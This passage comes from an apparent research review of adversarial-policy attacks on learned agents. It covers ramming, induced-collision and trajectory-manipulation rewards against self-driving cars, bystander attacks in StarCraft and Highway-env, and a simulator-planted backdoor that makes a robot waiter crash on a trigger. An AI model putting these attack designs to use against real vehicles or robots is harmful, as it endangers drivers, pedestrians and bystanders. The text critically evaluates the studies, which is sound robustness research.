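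| Simulated time to collision | 22.4 seconds | 51.3 seconds |

Behzadan and Munir conclude that the learned driver is more resilient to direct collisions, because the adversary took longer to train against it and longer to hit it. They also treat a high return for the adversary as a sign of a less robust victim, and the learned driver did worse by that measure.

The returns are hard to interpret. The adversary can earn at most 200 per timestep, so a return of 13,900 requires at least 70 timesteps of contact, and 15,400 requires at least 77. If each return comes from a single episode, the adversary must have kept pushing or scraping against the victim after the first impact, and the return depends on how long the contact lasted as well as how easily it began.

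The time to collision depends partly on the victims' speeds, since a faster car is harder to catch, but Behzadan and Munir don't report those speeds. They also don't report how soon either driver would crash without the adversary. The experiment therefore ranks two drivers against one kind of attacker but can't show how much of the danger came from the attack.

They also propose two attacks that they didn't test. In an induced collision, the adversary makes the victim hit something else:

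$$R_t=C_\nu c_\nu-d_t-C_\alpha c_\alpha$$

Here c_ν indicates that the victim collided with another object, c_α indicates that the adversary collided, and the constants C weight the two. In trajectory manipulation, the adversary uses the victim's collision avoidance to push it towards a path the attacker has chosen. The adversary's reward falls as the victim gets further from that path. A real attacker might prefer these two attacks to ramming, because they can leave the attacker's own car undamaged.

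Behzadan and Munir say their method is guaranteed to succeed if the adversary's goal is achievable. Reinforcement learning with neural networks has no such guarantee in general, so a failed search for crashes wouldn't prove that a car was safe.

### When a crash proves a flaw

Gleave and colleagues describe this threat model as similar to their own, but avoided driving because even an optimal policy may be exploitable there.

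In a zero-sum game, an adversary that pushes the victim below its equilibrium result has exposed a flaw in the victim's policy. Driving is not zero-sum, because drivers mostly share the goal of arriving without a crash. Even the best driving policy relies on other people wanting to stay alive, so someone who doesn't care about crashing can exploit it.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 10 metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. With brakes that act instantly and slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, it needs

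$$\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{13.9^2}{2\times7}\approx 13.8\ \text{metres}$$

to stop. If it has no room to swerve, it hits the pedestrian at about 26 km/h, however good its policy is. It could have avoided this by driving below 43 km/h. But to be safe from anyone who might step out 2 metres ahead, it would have to drive past every pedestrian at 19 km/h or less. A policy that accepts some risk from people who behave very unusually may well be the best one available.

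Behzadan and Munir call a situation an inevitable collision state if the vehicle will crash whatever path it takes. A crash is evidence of a flaw only if a reasonable driver would have avoided entering that state.

*ARC* (2021), the paper on the Adversarially Robust Control method, trains an adversarial car to make the vehicle behind run into it, with a reward that rises as the gap between them shrinks. It limits the adversary's actions and states so that the victim could have prevented every collision. Training also varies the coefficient of friction from 0.4 to 1.0, which covers roads from slippery to dry.

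A simple calculation shows how much such a limit can change. If both cars travel at speed v, the follower reacts after τ seconds, and the cars brake at rates a_f and a_l (with the leader braking at least as hard), then the follower can stop in time if the gap is at least

$$g=v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2a_f}-\frac{v^2}{2a_l}$$

At 90 km/h, a follower that reacts in half a second and brakes as hard as the leader needs a gap of 12.5 metres to avoid a collision. If the leader could stop instantly, which no real car can do, the follower would need about 57 metres when braking at the rate in the pedestrian example. A follower that starts 20 metres behind has therefore made a mistake if it hits a leader that brakes normally, but not necessarily if the leader stops instantly.

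Another way to check whether crashes reveal a flaw in the victim is to put other drivers in the same situation. *Single-step Options for Adversary Driving* (2019) describes collision as unavoidable in its adversarial setting, though this presumably applies to only some cases, since one planning method crashed in 14.2 per cent of them. The study's trained driver also did better than three human testers. If careful people rarely crash against the same adversary, the victim has a flaw that needs fixing, but if they crash as often as the victim does, the adversary is probably just dangerous.

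### Bystanders that make the victim fail

An adversary can be a bystander instead of the victim's opponent. Peng and colleagues trained neutral agents as adversaries that weren't allowed to attack the victims. In the StarCraft II tasks, the victims fought units controlled by the game while neutral units moved among them. In the driving tasks, the neutral agents were other cars on the road.

| Task | Victims' win rate without attack | Under attack |
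|---|---|---|
| One soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| One large walker against 30 small creatures, with a time limit | 100% | 10% |
| Eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed team of ten against an identical team | 96% | 0% |
| Highway: three victim cars, three adversaries, two other cars | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection: one victim car, three adversaries, two other cars | 72% | 28% |

The paper claims that the attack cuts every win rate from at least 95 per cent to at most 10 per cent, but this is wrong for both driving tasks. The intersection result is also less striking than the others because the victim failed 28 per cent of the time without an attack.

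The StarCraft victims had trained with neutral units that moved at random, so having such units around wasn't new to them. This makes it more likely that they lost because of what the units did. It doesn't show whether the units confused the victims or simply got in their way, and Peng and colleagues didn't test this by hiding the units from the victims.

The objection about shared tasks also applies to driving. Peng and colleagues count a car as failing if it collides, arrives late or drives against the traffic. On a three-lane highway, three cars driving slowly side by side can make every car behind them late, whatever policies those cars follow. Separate figures for collisions and late arrivals would help show whether the victims failed because of a flaw in their policies or because the road was blocked.

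The highway attack needs three of the eight cars to cooperate, although each adversary sees only part of the road. Adding adversaries strengthened the attack in StarCraft too, but Peng and colleagues warn that it also makes detection more likely. The driving simulator, Highway-env, uses simplified vehicle motion and has no realistic cameras or laser sensors, so the experiments test the victims' decisions but not how they perceive the road.

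Defences designed for altered inputs may offer little protection against bystanders. With one such defence, CAMP, the victim in the one-against-one battle won 6 per cent of games under attack, compared with 4 per cent without it. Training with PATROL raised the win rate to 82 per cent, but the rate fell to 38 per cent when the attackers retrained with a different number of adversaries.

### Drones, robot sports and trading

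Drones are in some ways easier targets than cars, because an attacker can buy the same model, practise over an empty field and replace a broken propeller cheaply. Behzadan and Munir cite work from 2015 on changing a drone's flight path by threatening to collide with it. The attack exploits a reaction the drone needs for safety, so removing it would cause other accidents. Collision avoidance can also fail without an attacker. Behzadan and Munir cite an analysis which found that TCAS, the collision-avoidance system used on airliners, could lead aircraft in crowded airspace into states where a collision was inevitable, even though it had met the US regulator's safety requirements.

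Robot sports are the closest match to the simulated games. The contest is nearly zero-sum, contact is often legal, and teams have a motive to attack because they want to win. A team that keeps its software unchanged during a tournament also gives its rivals a fixed victim. A few matches are not nearly enough to train an adversary, so a rival would need the team's code and an accurate simulator of the robots, or a similar agent to practise on. The referee can also change the result, since a goalie that lies twitching on the ground may break the rules.

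These physical obstacles do not apply when the game is software, and the same approach later beat superhuman Go programs. Automated trading does not have these obstacles either, and a successful attacker could make money directly. In a thinly traded stock, the attacker's orders could also make up much of the market data that the victim observes.

But every practice trade can lose money, other traders keep changing the market, and the attacker may not know which orders come from the victim. Many markets also ban orders placed to mislead others. Gleave mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $460 million through automated trading failures. The loss shows how expensive a faulty trading program can be, but nobody attacked the firm, so it isn't evidence of how easily an opponent could exploit one.

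### Tests on physical robots

Researchers have made learned policies fail on real robots, but mostly without using an opponent. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) describes objects with surface patterns designed in simulation and tested on a Fetch robot with a wrist camera. The patterned object misled the robot when it was supposed to reach for a soup can or a cube. The attack was slightly less effective than in simulation because of differences in lighting, shadows and print quality. This suggests that attacks developed in a simulator can work on real robots, but a physical opponent would also have to keep its balance and react to the robot, which a patterned object doesn't have to do.

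In *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), the attacker controls the victim's training simulator and uses it to plant a hidden response to a trigger. A robot waiter trained this way carried a ball to a table as intended until the trigger appeared, then turned sharply left, crashed and dropped the ball. The attack worked on real hardware, but it used a weakness that the attacker had created, whereas an adversarial policy has to find an existing one.

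The closest physical test comes from *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023), which reports the first successful attack on real robot swarms. The attacker controls one member of a cooperating team and uses its behaviour to steer the others towards the worst joint result. A second agent learns which harmful action to target for each victim, and the adversary learns to induce those actions. The attacker needs no access to the victims' networks or sensors. However, Peng and colleagues criticized this attack because the victims may have done worse simply from losing a teammate.

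*Safety in Embodied AI*, a 2026 survey, lists the Berkeley attack and the exploration-bonus attack by Zheng and colleagues only under MuJoCo. It lists one attack from 2026, RedVLA, under real robots. RedVLA targets models that control a robot from images and written instructions. The survey applies the label "adversarial policy" broadly, including to attacks that alter a single robot's observations, so the RedVLA entry isn't evidence that a trained opponent has beaten a physical robot.

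A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that tested a trained opponent against a physical robot, car or drone. Companies may have run such tests privately, and others may have published them elsewhere.

A first experiment could use small robots rather than cars or full-sized humanoids. Researchers could train an adversary in a simulator against a copy of one robot's policy, then have two real robots play. They would also need games against a normal opponent and games in which the victim can't see the adversary, to tell whether the victim failed because of what it saw the adversary do or merely tripped.
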